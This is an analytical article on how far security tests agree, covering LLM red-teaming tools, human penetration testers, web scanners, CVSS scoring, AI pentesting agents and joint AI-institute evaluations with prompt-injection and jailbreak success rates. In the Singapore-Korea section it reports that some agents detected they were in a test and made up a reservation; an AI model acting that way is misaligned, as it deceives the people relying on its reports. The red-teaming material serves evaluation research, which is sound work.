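This is useful for spotting bad detectors, but it doesn't show whether they overcount or undercount successful attacks. A detector with 60% precision and 90% recall has the same F1 score, 0.72, as one with 90% precision and 60% recall. If the true success rate on the labelled replies is 20%, the first detector will report 30% and the second about 13%. Users need both precision and recall to know whether a model is likely to be safer or more dangerous than its score indicates.

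Where the developers have measured a detector's errors, garak also accounts for them in its confidence intervals. For detectors they have not yet measured, garak calculates the interval as if the detector made no errors. In a category like Misleading, such an interval could be narrow but far from the true value.

garak's full log at least makes such errors recoverable. It contains the prompts and replies, so a client can have someone else score them without repeating the attacks.

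### Other tools, and agents that run them

*AVISE* (2026) names Giskard and Meta's Purple Llama, which includes CyberSecEval, alongside garak and PyRIT as prominent tools for testing language models. Promptfoo, also widely used, runs test cases that testers describe in a configuration file. Augustus (2026), a newer scanner, is advertised as having more than 210 attacks. Databricks, a data company, has packaged 14 tools, including PyRIT, in a free bundle called BlackIce, so testers don't have to install each one separately.

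Some testers now have an AI agent assemble their attacks. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes one such agent, which operators use through a text interface from the security company Dreadnode. The operator states an aim in ordinary language, and the agent composes the attacks, runs them and writes the report. The paper contrasts this with garak and PyRIT, which operators have to configure themselves.

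Such an agent could remove much of the difficulty that the Cloud Security Alliance found in PyRIT. But it also makes choices that an expert used to make, including which attacks to try, so two people who state the same aim may end up running different tests. A second tester would need a log of the agent's choices as well as the original request to repeat a test. Testers would still need a reliable scorer for the model's replies, and an operator who has never configured one may be less likely to question its results.

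## How far penetration testers and scanners agree about the same target

A penetration tester makes many more decisions than someone who runs a garak scan, so two competent testers may find different flaws in the same target. Researchers have rarely checked how often this happens. The available experiments involve cheap freelancers, students and developers, automated scanners and, since 2026, AI systems that can repeat a test many times. For several of these experiments, overlap can be calculated at least roughly, as the number of shared findings divided by the total number of distinct findings.

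### People who tested the same system

*Penetration Testing and Low-Cost Freelancing* describes hiring seven freelancers, at prices from $20 to $400, to test a login page built for the study with two serious flaws. One was a misspelled instruction to store a cookie, a piece of text that identifies a logged-in user. Browsers ignored the instruction, but a tester who noticed it could set the cookie by hand and become an administrator. The other flaw was a fixed password inside a deliberately tangled database query, which appeared in the site's replies.

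The $400 tester found the spelling mistake, a $40 tester found the password, and the other five found neither. For the two successful testers, overlap on the planted flaws was

overlap = 0 / 2 = 0

The $40 tester also got the cause wrong. The author had made the password look like a typical SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query, and the tester reported it as one.

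Two of the unsuccessful testers made the same mistake of thinking they had broken into the server, when they had only logged in to a honeypot that the author had installed to record them.

The author chose flaws that automated tools would miss, and most of these freelancers relied on automated tools, so the poor result was partly due to the experiment's design. Two flaws are also too few to measure overlap reliably. Still, the experiment shows how little a buyer can learn from a tester's profile. The $100 tester claimed more than 20 years of experience and had over 100 positive reviews, but took all the report's technical details from two scanners.

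In a larger experiment, published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to read the code of a small web application with seven known flaws. Nobody found all seven, and the more experienced developers were again not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones. Reviewers may therefore have differed partly in how sure they wanted to be before reporting a flaw, not only in what they noticed.

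Elder, Shu and colleagues (2021), in *Structuring a Comprehensive Software Security Course*, describe an exercise with many more testers and a much bigger target. Students at North Carolina State University each spent three hours looking for flaws in OpenMRS, a medical records system with more than 900,000 lines of code. The 63 students who agreed to share their results recorded over 450 flaws. After the researchers removed false reports and duplicates, 191 remained. Eighty of these were cross-site scripting flaws, which let an attacker run code in another visitor's browser.

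If every report had been genuine, each flaw would have appeared in 450 / 191 ≈ 2.4 reports on average, and each student would have found about seven flaws, or under 4% of the total. These totals don't determine the overlap between two students, which would be about 0.01 if the reports covered the 191 flaws evenly, but nearly 0.4 if every student had found the same four flaws and almost all the others had been found only once. Some of the low overlap was inevitable, because nobody can examine much of such a large system in three hours.

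None of these people worked for a professional testing firm on a normal engagement. The freelancers' employer said a penetration test usually costs from $1,000 to more than $100,000, and half of the students had a year or less of experience in the software industry. Knowles and colleagues interviewed British firms but did not compare two firms' work on the same system. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe, 2025) notes that there are few empirical studies of how penetration testers work and make decisions.

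Professional firms might agree more than the freelancers did, because they have more skill and time, but they might agree less on difficult flaws if each firm has its own specialities. To find out, a researcher would have to give several firms the same system, scope, access and number of days. Few clients have a reason to pay for that, and firms rarely publish their reports.

### Scanners on the same website

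Two scanners may agree no more than two people do, even though scanners do not get tired or bored. Doupé, Cova and Vigna (2010) explain why in *Why Johnny Can't Pentest*. A web scanner has three main parts: a crawler that looks for pages and forms, an attack component that sends hostile input to them, and an analysis component that checks the replies for signs of a flaw. If the crawler never reaches a page, the scanner will miss the flaws on it, however good the other two parts are.

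Doupé and colleagues built a photo-sharing site with 16 flaws and ran 11 scanners on it, with three levels of human help. Parts of the site were hard to crawl, such as a calendar that linked each day to the next without end and a form that a script created in the browser. The researchers concluded that crawling was as critical as detecting flaws, and that the scanners missed many classes of flaw entirely. One flaw let customers apply the same discount coupon repeatedly until their order was free. Scanners have little to detect in such a case because each request looks legitimate on its own.

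Scanners can agree because they share a weakness. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2020) tested six scanners that certify the websites of businesses taking card payments. On a test site with common web flaws, none of the six reported the SQL injection or the cross-site scripting. Only one reported cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a logged-in visitor's browser send a request the visitor did not intend. The other five gave the same wrong result on all three flaws.

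The same researchers also ran ZAP, a free scanner from outside the certification scheme. It found an SQL injection on the customers' login page but missed a similar one on the administrators' login page. A client who saw only ZAP's report might conclude that the administrators' page was safe.

A newer comparison, *SpiderSapien* (2026), introduces a scanner of the same name and reports that it found 32 verified cross-site scripting flaws, against 29 for its competitors combined. One competitor, YuraScanner, found 24 of those 29 in a single program, the online shop osCommerce. The competitors' findings overlapped on only one flaw, in WordPress. Most scanners reported nothing for many of the applications, so much of the disagreement was between a scanner that reached a flaw and others that did not.

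The researchers also had trouble deciding what to count. Some sites store what a visitor enters and show it again later. Once a scanner has planted code on such a site, the code may reappear after every later test and make every input look vulnerable. Another scanner, Arachni, reported two more flaws than SpiderSapien in a file manager, but because it had reused the same test code, the researchers could not determine whether the extra flaws were real or repeat detections of the first. The other scanners avoided this problem by using different code for each input.

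### When people rate the same flaw differently

Two testers who find the same flaw may still disagree about its severity. In CVSS, the scoring system that many British testers used, an analyst answers eight questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network. A formula turns the answers into a base score from 0 to 10. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 count as medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as high, and 9.0 or above as critical.

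Suppose an attacker leaves a comment containing code in a public guestbook, and the code runs in the browser of anyone who reads it. Two analysts agree that the attack works over a network, is easy, needs no account, and does limited damage to the secrecy and accuracy of data. They may still disagree on two questions. Does a victim "participate" in the attack by opening the page? And does the damage extend beyond the vulnerable component, given that the flaw is in the website but the code runs in the browser? Under version 3.1 of CVSS, their answers lead to these scores:

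| | Victim must take part | Victim need not take part |
|---|---|---|
| Damage stays within the component | 5.4 (medium) | 6.5 (medium) |
| Damage extends beyond it | 6.1 (medium) | 7.2 (high) |

If the client repairs high-severity flaws first, the order of repairs may depend on how the analyst read two definitions.

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 professional CVSS users to rate common types of flaw. Participants gave inconsistent answers to both of these questions and to the one about how an attacker reaches the flaw. Properties of CVSS, such as problematic questions, explained the errors better than the raters' experience did. About 30% of participants had never read the CVSS documents.

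Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated the same flaws again, and 68% of them changed a severity rating. That sounds as though people reversed most of their judgements, but each participant in the main study had rated four flaws. If each rating had a 25% chance of changing, independently of the others, the share of people with at least one change would be

1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.68

People who disagree with their own earlier ratings a quarter of the time are unlikely to agree consistently with each other. But the researchers chose flaws that they expected to cause inconsistency, so people may rate other flaws more consistently. Although 85% of participants thought CVSS inconsistent, 80% found it useful.

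Wunder and colleagues cite an earlier survey that had 384 participants and included randomly chosen flaws. In it, 38% of the ratings fell into a different severity band from the one in the US National Vulnerability Database. The survey used an older version of CVSS and measured agreement with an official score, not agreement between raters.

### AI testers that reach the same goal

Unlike a person, an AI tester can test the same system again with no memory of the first attempt, so researchers can repeat an identical test and see how much the result varies by chance.

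In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) ran 400 attacks on the same decoy server, 100 with each of four models. The models were already old or small when the study appeared in May. The server had three weaknesses: a shop website open to SQL injection, an account with a weak password, and a file server that anyone could access. An attack fully succeeded if it exploited all three within 25 steps.

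| Model | Full successes in 100 runs | Most common reason for failure |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | Failures were rare |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | Overloaded servers at Anthropic cut the run short (39 runs) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | The model used up its 25 steps (23 runs) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25 | The model declared the job finished too early (52 runs) |

In two runs of GPT-4o-mini, one would fully succeed and the other fail about half the time (2 × 0.56 × 0.44 ≈ 0.49). The table is a weaker guide to which model was the most consistent, because Erdem accidentally ran Claude at a setting that makes answers vary more, and the software kept more of the conversation for Qwen than for the other three models. The software also told models that were stuck to move on to the next stage, so a model without that help might have done worse.

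The success rates also depend on whether interrupted runs count as failures. Overloaded servers caused all 39 of Claude Sonnet 4's failures, so it succeeded in every run it could complete. A client who wants to know whether an AI tester will produce results has to count interrupted runs, but a researcher studying what the model can do may reasonably leave them out.

A tester that stops once it has taken over the network could also succeed in every run and still report different flaws each time. GPT-4o-mini followed 98 different strategies in its 100 runs, and Gemini followed 48. The owner of a network wants to know about every way in, even though an attacker needs only one.

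### AI testers that list flaws

Three studies from 2026 asked AI systems for a list of flaws, which comes closer to what a client buys. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, published in June, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) had Claude models examine ten small JavaScript projects. They ran each of five combinations of model and effort setting five times and compared the results with 44 findings from Snyk Code, a scanner sold by their own company.

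Counting each combination separately, the models matched 158 of the scanner's findings at least once, and 134 of these appeared in all five runs. The models also made 161 distinct extra reports, which were much less stable:

| Number of runs in which an extra report appeared | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra reports | 80 | 24 | 23 | 12 | 22 |

From these counts, one round of runs contained 71 extra reports on average, and two rounds shared 38.5 of them. The average overlap was therefore about

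38.5 / (71 + 71 − 38.5) ≈ 0.37

For the findings that matched the scanner's, the same calculation gives between 0.90 and 0.94, depending on how often the other 24 appeared.

Part of this contrast comes from the counting rules. A report matched the scanner's list if it named the same type of flaw, even in a different file. An extra report counted as a repeat only if the type, file and line were all the same. If a model reported the same extra flaw at line 40 in one run and at line 41 in the next, it would be counted as two flaws.

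Repetition also does not show that a report is correct. In one project, all 25 runs reported an SQL injection that could not happen, because the function logged the query but never sent it to a database. In another, all 25 runs reported a probably real SQL injection that Snyk's scanner had missed. The scanner returned the same results every time, an overlap of 1, so it missed that injection every time.

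In September, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) scanned one version of Pillow, a Python image library, ten times for *The History Is the Detector*. Their tool uses fixed rules to find places in the code that resemble past flaws, and a language model then judges each one. The rules selected the same 8,115 places every time, so only the model's judgement could vary.

Each run reported between 125 and 147 findings, which looks steady, but the runs did not report the same ones. Together they produced 243 distinct findings, of which 56 appeared in all ten runs and 55 in only one. The average run had 134 findings, and a second run added about 32 new ones. Two runs therefore shared about 102 findings out of 166, so

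overlap = 102 / 166 ≈ 0.61

Wu and colleagues did not confirm that these findings were real flaws. The figure measures how consistently the model judged the same code.

In *From Controlled to the Wild*, Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) at Ethiack, a security testing company, tested AI penetration testers on three applications with 108 known flaws. No system found all the flaws in a single run. For one system, Strix with Claude Sonnet 4.6, pooling three runs nearly doubled the share of known flaws it found. If three equally productive runs together find exactly twice as many flaws as one run, the average overlap between pairs of runs must be roughly 0.20 to 0.33. Since the share didn't quite double, the actual overlap was probably a little higher.

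Different tools disagree as well. Wu and colleagues ran five set-ups on an older version of wolfSSL, an encryption library, and checked the results against 64 flaws that its developers later disclosed. Two set-ups of their own tool found 35 of the flaws between them, and OpenAI's tool found 22. The three outside tools, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Visa, together found eight flaws that Wu's tool had missed. Wu's tool must therefore have found at least 14 of OpenAI's 22, so the two tools shared between 0.33 and 0.63 of all the flaws that either found.

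This case also provides a check on capture-recapture, the method that estimates the total number of flaws from two testers' results. With at least 14 shared flaws, the estimate is at most

35 × 22 / 14 = 55

but the code contained at least 64. The estimate is too low because some flaws were hard for every tool. All five set-ups missed 21 of the 64, including four in types of file that none of them could read.

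### Which disagreements a written method can remove

Scope is the easiest cause of disagreement to deal with. A client can give every tester the same list of pages, accounts and permissions. Giving scanners that list would also prevent some of the differences that come from crawling. The list has to be detailed, because "the website" may mean the public pages to one tester and the administrators' area to another.

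Written rules can also settle most disputes about what counts as a finding. One of the students reported that OpenMRS revealed the address of its database, but the address appeared on a page designed to show it to administrators. A rule could require testers to check who is supposed to see the information before they report a leak. A rule for scoring severity could specify whether opening a page counts as taking part in an attack, which would make scores more consistent even if some analysts disagreed with the rule.

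A method can set the number of hours, but on a system the size of OpenMRS, two equally careful testers with three hours each will look in different places. The freelancers' employer observed that a creative tester may pursue an unusual attack for so long that too little time remains for the rest of the system. Setting a time limit for each area would prevent this, but it could stop the tester just before the attack works.

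Results still vary by chance when everything else is the same, but a method can reduce this effect by specifying enough repetitions. Happe describes a researcher who gave OpenAI's o3 model the same task 100 times. The model found a serious flaw in Linux in 8 of those runs. At that rate, a tester would need 36 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the flaw at least once.

In the Pillow study, three runs found 76% of what ten runs found, and five found 86%. More runs also add false reports. When Conde and colleagues pooled three runs of another system, PentAGI with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of its reports that were correct fell markedly. The human equivalent of another run is another tester, which costs much more.

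Differences in skill are the hardest cause of disagreement to remove. A written method could have told the freelancers to read each of the site's replies by hand, and more of them might then have spotted the misspelled instruction, but it could not have given them the skill to untangle the database query. Judging by the 30 developers, hiring for experience isn't a dependable way to get that skill.

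A method can also increase agreement by making every tester miss the same flaws. Pillow's developers disclosed and fixed 21 vulnerabilities after releasing the version that Wu and colleagues scanned. The tool's fixed rules and filters excluded 16 of these before any code reached the language model, in eight cases because the tool had no rule for that type of flaw. A typical run reported one of the 21, and all ten runs together reported four. More runs could have found at most one more.

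## What happened when government AI institutes ran the same tests

Several governments have set up AI institutes that test models, and the institutes have checked how closely their results match when they agree on a test in advance. An international network of ten members, including the US, the UK, Singapore, Japan and the European Union, formed in 2024 and ran three joint exercises in 2024 and 2025. Singapore and South Korea ran their own joint test in 2026. Most of these tests used fixed questions or tasks, so they were more systematic than ordinary red-teaming.

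### One model, three institutes

In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) wanted to learn about joint testing rather than the model, so it didn't matter that the questions were probably too easy to reveal anything new.

All three institutes used GSM8K, a public set of school maths problems. They showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to write out its reasoning before answering. The US and Singapore used the same eight examples. The model scored 96.4% in the US test and 94.8% in the UK test, but only 89.9% in Singapore's.

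To find the cause, the institutes exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. Their programs differed in output parsing (how a program picks the final answer out of the model's text) and in token limits (how much the model can write). Either difference can cause a right answer to be scored as wrong. Suppose the answer is 72, and the model ends with "He has 72 apples, 12 more than before." A program that takes the last number will record 12. If the token limit cuts the model off mid-reasoning, the program has no final answer to record.

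After the institutes aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. Its error rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so the set-up had caused more than 60% of the errors it first recorded. The UK and US scores still differed by 1.6 points, slightly more than their reported margins of 0.6 and 0.5 combined.

The second test used SQuAD2.0, a set of reading comprehension questions, some of which can't be answered from the passage. For those, a model should indicate that the passage doesn't contain the answer instead of inventing one. This time the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts. The F1 score gives partial credit for an answer that shares words with the correct one.

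| Institute | Worked examples | Reasoning written out | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| US | None | Yes | Detailed, and tuned to this test | 82.7 |

These scores are all valid, but the UK measured how the model performs with little help, while the US measured how it performs after someone has worked on the prompt. The US changed both the written reasoning and the instructions, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed to the 9.4-point gap. The institutes discussed reporting a range of scores across prompting strategies and registering the details of an experiment before running it.

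The members removed much of this variation from their second exercise, which they presented in February 2025. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and the UK ran the cybersecurity tests with prompts that the members had agreed on beforehand. The members did not have to reconcile the results afterwards, but they also learned less about whether institutes working separately would agree. Reviewers still found room for interpretation when judging the model's replies, even within one language and with detailed guides.

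### Scoring agents in nine languages

The third exercise, in 2025, tested agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the part on cybersecurity (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*).

In the first part, Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests that led the agent to a file containing a malicious instruction. A third group could go wrong without an attacker, such as posting tweets from a file in which one tweet contained a password. Two language models and human annotators marked each run as a pass or fail.

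The UK AI Security Institute's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, reports that the two scoring models disagreed with the annotators in about 23% and 28% of cases on average, or about 36 and 44 verdicts on 156 tasks. Disagreement ranged by language from 15% to 36% for the better scorer and from 23% to 41% for the other, and was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

Scorers and annotators often disagreed about partial compliance, where an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. Annotators failed the agent for starting, while some scorers passed it because it hadn't finished. The scorers were usually more lenient than the annotators, but in Mandarin both scorers were stricter. In Farsi, one scorer was mostly too lenient on fraud but more often too strict on sensitive information, so no single correction would have fixed its results.

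Seah and colleagues report that the annotators also sometimes disagreed with each other about the same run, for instance over whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. In doubtful cases, some annotators forced a verdict and others marked the case "not applicable". The 23% and 28% therefore include disagreements that two people might also have had.

For the cybersecurity part, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models on hacking exercises from the public collections Cybench and Intercode. They started from common settings, with ten attempts at each exercise, and then changed one setting at a time.

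Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more varied, hurt Model E's performance but hardly affected Model F's. On Intercode, Model E's average score fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures. (The report's list of key findings swaps the two models' names, apparently by mistake, and UK AISI's summary repeats the swap.) The difference may arise because Model F could choose each new piece of text only from the 64 most likely options, while Model E had no such limit. Two institutes that use the same temperature could therefore still run different tests if they set this limit differently.

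Model E used up its token budget in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench, but doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens brought almost no extra successes because the model was mostly repeating itself.

Some failures came from flaws in the tests. The instructions for one Intercode exercise named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Both models failed all ten attempts at another exercise, in which an agent could not download a file that the researchers could open in an ordinary browser. Failures like these may have made the models look less capable than they were.

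### Singapore and Korea build the same test twice

The Singapore and Korean institutes then tested directly whether changing the environment would change the findings. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) report in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* that each institute designed six tasks and both ran all twelve. The tasks tested whether an agent would leak information while doing routine work, with no attacker involved.

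In one task, an assistant at a company called Global Mavens has to arrange a meeting with a supplier and email a summary of the last meeting to all five participants. Its notes also contain a reminder to consider suing the supplier. The assistant should send the reminder only to its three colleagues. The institutes scored correctness partly by whether the colleagues received the reminder, and safety by whether the supplier's staff did.

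Both institutes ran the same three models ten times on each task. They used the same fourth model to play the user and to score the runs against the same lists of yes-or-no criteria. Each institute built the rest of its test setup independently.

| | Singapore | Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Testing software | Its own | Based on Inspect, the UK institute's open framework |
| Agent's tools | Simulated or run locally | Live services or run locally |
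| Simulated user | Took turns with the agent in conversation | Replied when the agent used an "ask user" tool |
| Limit on each run | 60 steps | 150 messages |

The next table combines the results of the twelve tasks, using the counts that Baek and colleagues published. A run counts as fully correct or fully safe if it met every criterion that applied.

| Model | Fully correct, Singapore | Fully correct, Korea | Fully safe, Singapore | Fully safe, Korea |
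|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54% | 56% | 49% | 49% |
| B | 66% | 51% | 81% | 77% |
| C | 57% | 47% | 46% | 43% |

The safety findings hardly changed between the two environments. Model B was clearly the safest in both, and no model's safety figure moved by more than about four points. On correctness, however, Model B came first in Singapore and Model A came first in Korea. Model A's five-point lead in Korea is small enough to be chance, but Model B's 15-point drop between institutes is harder to attribute to chance.

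Part of the difference comes from how the institutes handled unfinished runs. Singapore stopped 17 runs that had reached the limit and left them out of its scores, while Korea had none. If Singapore had counted them as incorrect, Model B would have scored 63% and Model C 53%, which is closer to Korea's results.

Individual tasks show the same mixture. In one, a pushy customer asks about a late laptop and demands the supplier's name and prices, which the agent must not reveal. In both environments, Models A and C handled the order well but often disclosed protected information, while Model B never disclosed any, so a client would have learned the same thing from either institute.

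A flight-booking task was less stable. The model simulating the user sometimes made up details, and in one run it supplied a confirmation number for a booking that didn't exist. Two institutes can therefore use the same scenario and still give their agents different conversations. Some agents also detected that they were in a test and made up a reservation instead of trying again.

Baek and colleagues conclude that results are hard to reproduce when institutes build their software separately, even when they use the same tasks. They can't say which difference mattered most, because the tools, the user's role and the limits all changed together. To find out, the institutes would have to change one of these at a time, which is roughly how the three institutes in the 2024 exercise traced Singapore's low maths score to two settings.

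The scoring model agreed with human reviewers much more often than in 2025. Reviewers checked 36 runs from each institute and agreed with the model on 99.3% of the criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 23% disagreement rate from 2025, which counted whole runs instead of single criteria. In Singapore's sample, the reviewer and the model disagreed on at least one criterion in 8.3% of runs. That is still much lower than 23%, although the tasks and models were different.

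The wording of the criteria probably helped. The institutes asked whether an email contained an API key (a password that programs use) rather than whether it contained "sensitive information". Disputes remained over how to score an agent that failed early. One agent read only the titles of some records and never opened the parts that held secrets. The scoring model rated this safe, while the human reviewer said the agent hadn't faced the risk at all.

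### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions for comparing attack success rates, and both help to explain the institutes' results. The first is conceptual coherence, which means the two rates must estimate quantities worth comparing. The second is measurement validity, which means each rate must accurately measure the quantity it is supposed to.

They illustrate the first condition with a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. Adding patients would make both figures more precise, but the comparison would still be meaningless. Using the three reading scores from 2024 to rank the institutes' accuracy would create a similar problem, because the model had different help in each test. Singapore's first maths score broke the second condition. It was meant to measure the same ability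 as the other two, but the software measured it badly.

Attack success rates often fail the first condition because testers count attempts differently. Suppose two institutes send the same harmful requests to the same model, and every request has a 10% chance of working on each attempt. An institute that tries each request once will report a success rate of about 10%. One that makes ten independent attempts at each request, and counts a success if any of them works, will report about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

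A reader can't reliably convert one figure into the other, because the best-of-ten rate also depends on how the successes are spread across the requests.

| Chance of success for each request | Average per attempt | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Every request: 10% | 10% | 65% |
| Half the requests: 20%; the other half: 0% | 10% | 45% |
| One request in ten: 100%; the rest: 0% | 10% | 10% |

Chouldechova and colleagues found this effect in Llama 2 chat models. As they raised the temperature, the success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20%, except at the highest settings. The success rate for the best of 49 attempts rose because many requests that had almost never worked now worked occasionally. A tester who looked only at the best-of-49 rate might conclude that a higher temperature made each attempt more dangerous.

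The agents in the 2025 exercise were inconsistent too. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode exercises in some but not all of its ten attempts, and Model E did the same on 39. An institute that made only one attempt at each exercise could therefore have recorded either a success or a failure on about half of them.

The second condition covers the requests as well as the scorer, because a high success rate is weak evidence about safety when the requests don't clearly break the rules. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 requests that were supposed to break AI companies' rules. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of the ten requests about political activities, and clearly would not for two. The other seven were borderline.

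To meet both conditions, testers need to state what counts as success, which kinds of requests their sample represents, and what the attacker knows and can do. They also need to check the scorer on each attack method and each model.

### Why open-ended red-teaming is harder to compare

Agreement is easier to reach when the tests are fixed. The institutes chose the tasks and criteria together, and in the Singapore-Korea test they also shared the scorer. Red-teamers, like penetration testers, usually also decide what to look for, which attacks to try and when to stop, so their results can differ for more reasons.

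The institutes' own guidance is limited to the easier case, automated testing. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced that the network, by then renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, had completed its first best-practice document in July 2026. The document covers tests that use repeatable methods and score each item without direct human judgement, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). After an earlier meeting in San Diego, UK AISI wrote that best practice for testing whole AI systems, as opposed to models, was still unsettled.

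It is unclear whether anyone has published a study in which independent red teams attack the same AI system and compare their findings. In Singapore's contest, many people attacked the same applications, but the organisers had already chosen what participants should extract.

The closest substitute may be a simulation in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026). Feffer also led the 2024 survey of red-teaming. The simulation kept the attacker the same and changed only its instructions. Five organisations, including Anthropic, Meta and the UK institute, had used the original instructions with human red-teamers. A language model rewrote each organisation's instructions for three kinds of harm and three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. Another copy of that model then wrote 100 attacks from each version and refined them against five target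 models.

The instructions measurably affected how often attacks succeeded. The success rate was 21.7% when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not. It was 15.1% when they defined the harm and 18.7% when they did not. These comparisons are weak evidence about the effect of examples or definitions alone, because the five original texts also differed in other ways.

The researchers controlled the kind of harm and the level of detail directly, so the evidence on their effects is stronger. A typical change in the kind of harm multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change of target model multiplied them by about 1.31. These changes would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. Two teams testing the same model for different harms could therefore get success rates that differ almost as much as those of one team testing two models.

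More detailed instructions sometimes led to fewer successful attacks. Against GLM-5.2, one of the better-guarded targets, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions asked only for physical harm. The rate fell to 5.3% when they named a specific danger, such as making the poison ricin, because the model recognised and refused the more explicit requests. For psychological harm, though, the most detailed instructions worked best across the five targets. Feffer and colleagues found the same main patterns with a more capable language model as the attacker, but human red-teamers might depart from their instructions more freely.

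## Whether checklists narrow what testers find

Critics argue that checklists direct testers' attention and take up time they could use to look elsewhere, so even careful testers will miss flaws that nobody thought to list. Herzog similarly feared that new testers would treat the prescribed steps as the whole job.

Defenders of checklists reply that testers without one return to familiar attacks, as crowd workers did in some of the AI exercises that Feffer and colleagues surveyed in 2024. With a list, testers try areas they would otherwise have skipped.

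Both arguments can be right about the same test. Suppose an application has ten areas, a checklist covers eight of them, and a tester has 40 hours. With the checklist, the tester spends five hours on each listed area and none on the other two. Without it, the tester spends 15 hours on each of two favourite areas, both on the list, and 75 minutes on each of the other eight. The checklist quadruples the time spent on six areas, but the tester misses any flaw in the two unlisted areas and any flaw in the favourite areas that takes more than five hours to find. Which approach finds more depends on where the flaws are and how long they take to find.

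### Four ways of testing medical records software

*Improving the Security of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Austin, 2011) compared four techniques on two open-source systems, OpenEMR and Tolven. The two manual techniques were systematic testing, with 137 written test cases for each system, and exploratory testing. The two that used tools were dynamic testing, which sends hostile input to the running program, and static analysis, which searches the source code without running it.

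Austin and Laurie Williams published the comparison together. A 2013 follow-up, *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques*, added a third system, PatientOS. Exploration did badly in these studies. One person found nothing in Tolven in 15 hours, and another found one flaw in PatientOS in 14 hours. The follow-up concluded that systematic manual testing was more effective than exploration. Systematic testing also found the most design flaws, such as a missing login check, while static analysis found the most coding errors.

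Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022), in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, repeated the comparison on OpenMRS, a much larger system. The exploratory testers were the North Carolina students who each searched it for three hours. For the systematic part, students and researchers based 131 test cases on OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard. In one test case, the tester tries to create an account with the password "Passw0rd". Two people ran each test, and a third settled any disagreement. The researchers also ran two dynamic tools and two static ones, then merged duplicate reports so that each independently fixable flaw counted once.

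| | Systematic | Exploratory | Dynamic | Static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct flaws | 37 | 185 | 23 | 823 |
| More severe flaws | 32 | 165 | 17 | 142 |
| Flaws that no other technique found | 11 | 157 | 13 | 822 |
| OWASP Top 10 categories covered, out of 9 in scope | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Average flaws per hour | 0.69 | 2.22 | 0.55 | 1.17 |

The hourly rates come from a separate comparison of student teams, who reported their own times. Exploration's lead over each of the other techniques was statistically significant.

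The techniques found largely different flaws. Of the 1,033 distinct flaws, 1,003 came from one technique only, though static analysis accounts for most of these and many of its findings were minor. The published totals imply that the two manual techniques had 24 flaws in common, so

overlap = 24 / (37 + 185 − 24) ≈ 0.12

The explorers found five times as many flaws as the written tests did, so the overlap could not have exceeded 0.20. They found about two-thirds of the flaws that the written tests found, plus 161 that those tests missed.

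### What the written tests found and missed

The comparison behind these totals, which seem to favour the critics, was uneven. The explorers spent 186 hours in total, far more effort than running 131 test cases takes. They also explored at the end of the course, after writing and running systematic tests on the same software, so they had already learned from a list even though they explored without one.

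The exploratory testers' findings were concentrated in one category, as defenders of checklists would expect. Of the 185 flaws they found, 119 were injection flaws, and 100 of those were cross-site scripting. They also often found the same flaws as one another. Student teams averaged 2.22 flaws per hour, but the 62 students together found only 185 distinct flaws in 186 hours, or about one per hour. Apparently, more than half of their findings were duplicates.

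The students also crowded onto the same topics when they wrote a list of tests. Of the more than 390 systematic test cases they wrote, only 86 went into the final set. The researchers rejected some for poor quality, but many were duplicates, because teams working separately tended to choose the easier security topics. A shared list prevents this kind of duplication only if someone coordinates who writes and runs each test.

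The written tests found flaws in all nine categories in scope, while exploration found flaws in seven. The two extra categories came from a single flaw that the researchers counted under both, which weakens the evidence for lists. However, the written tests' findings were more evenly spread across categories. Their largest category, login and identity failures, made up about a third of the total, while injection made up nearly two-thirds of the explorers' findings.

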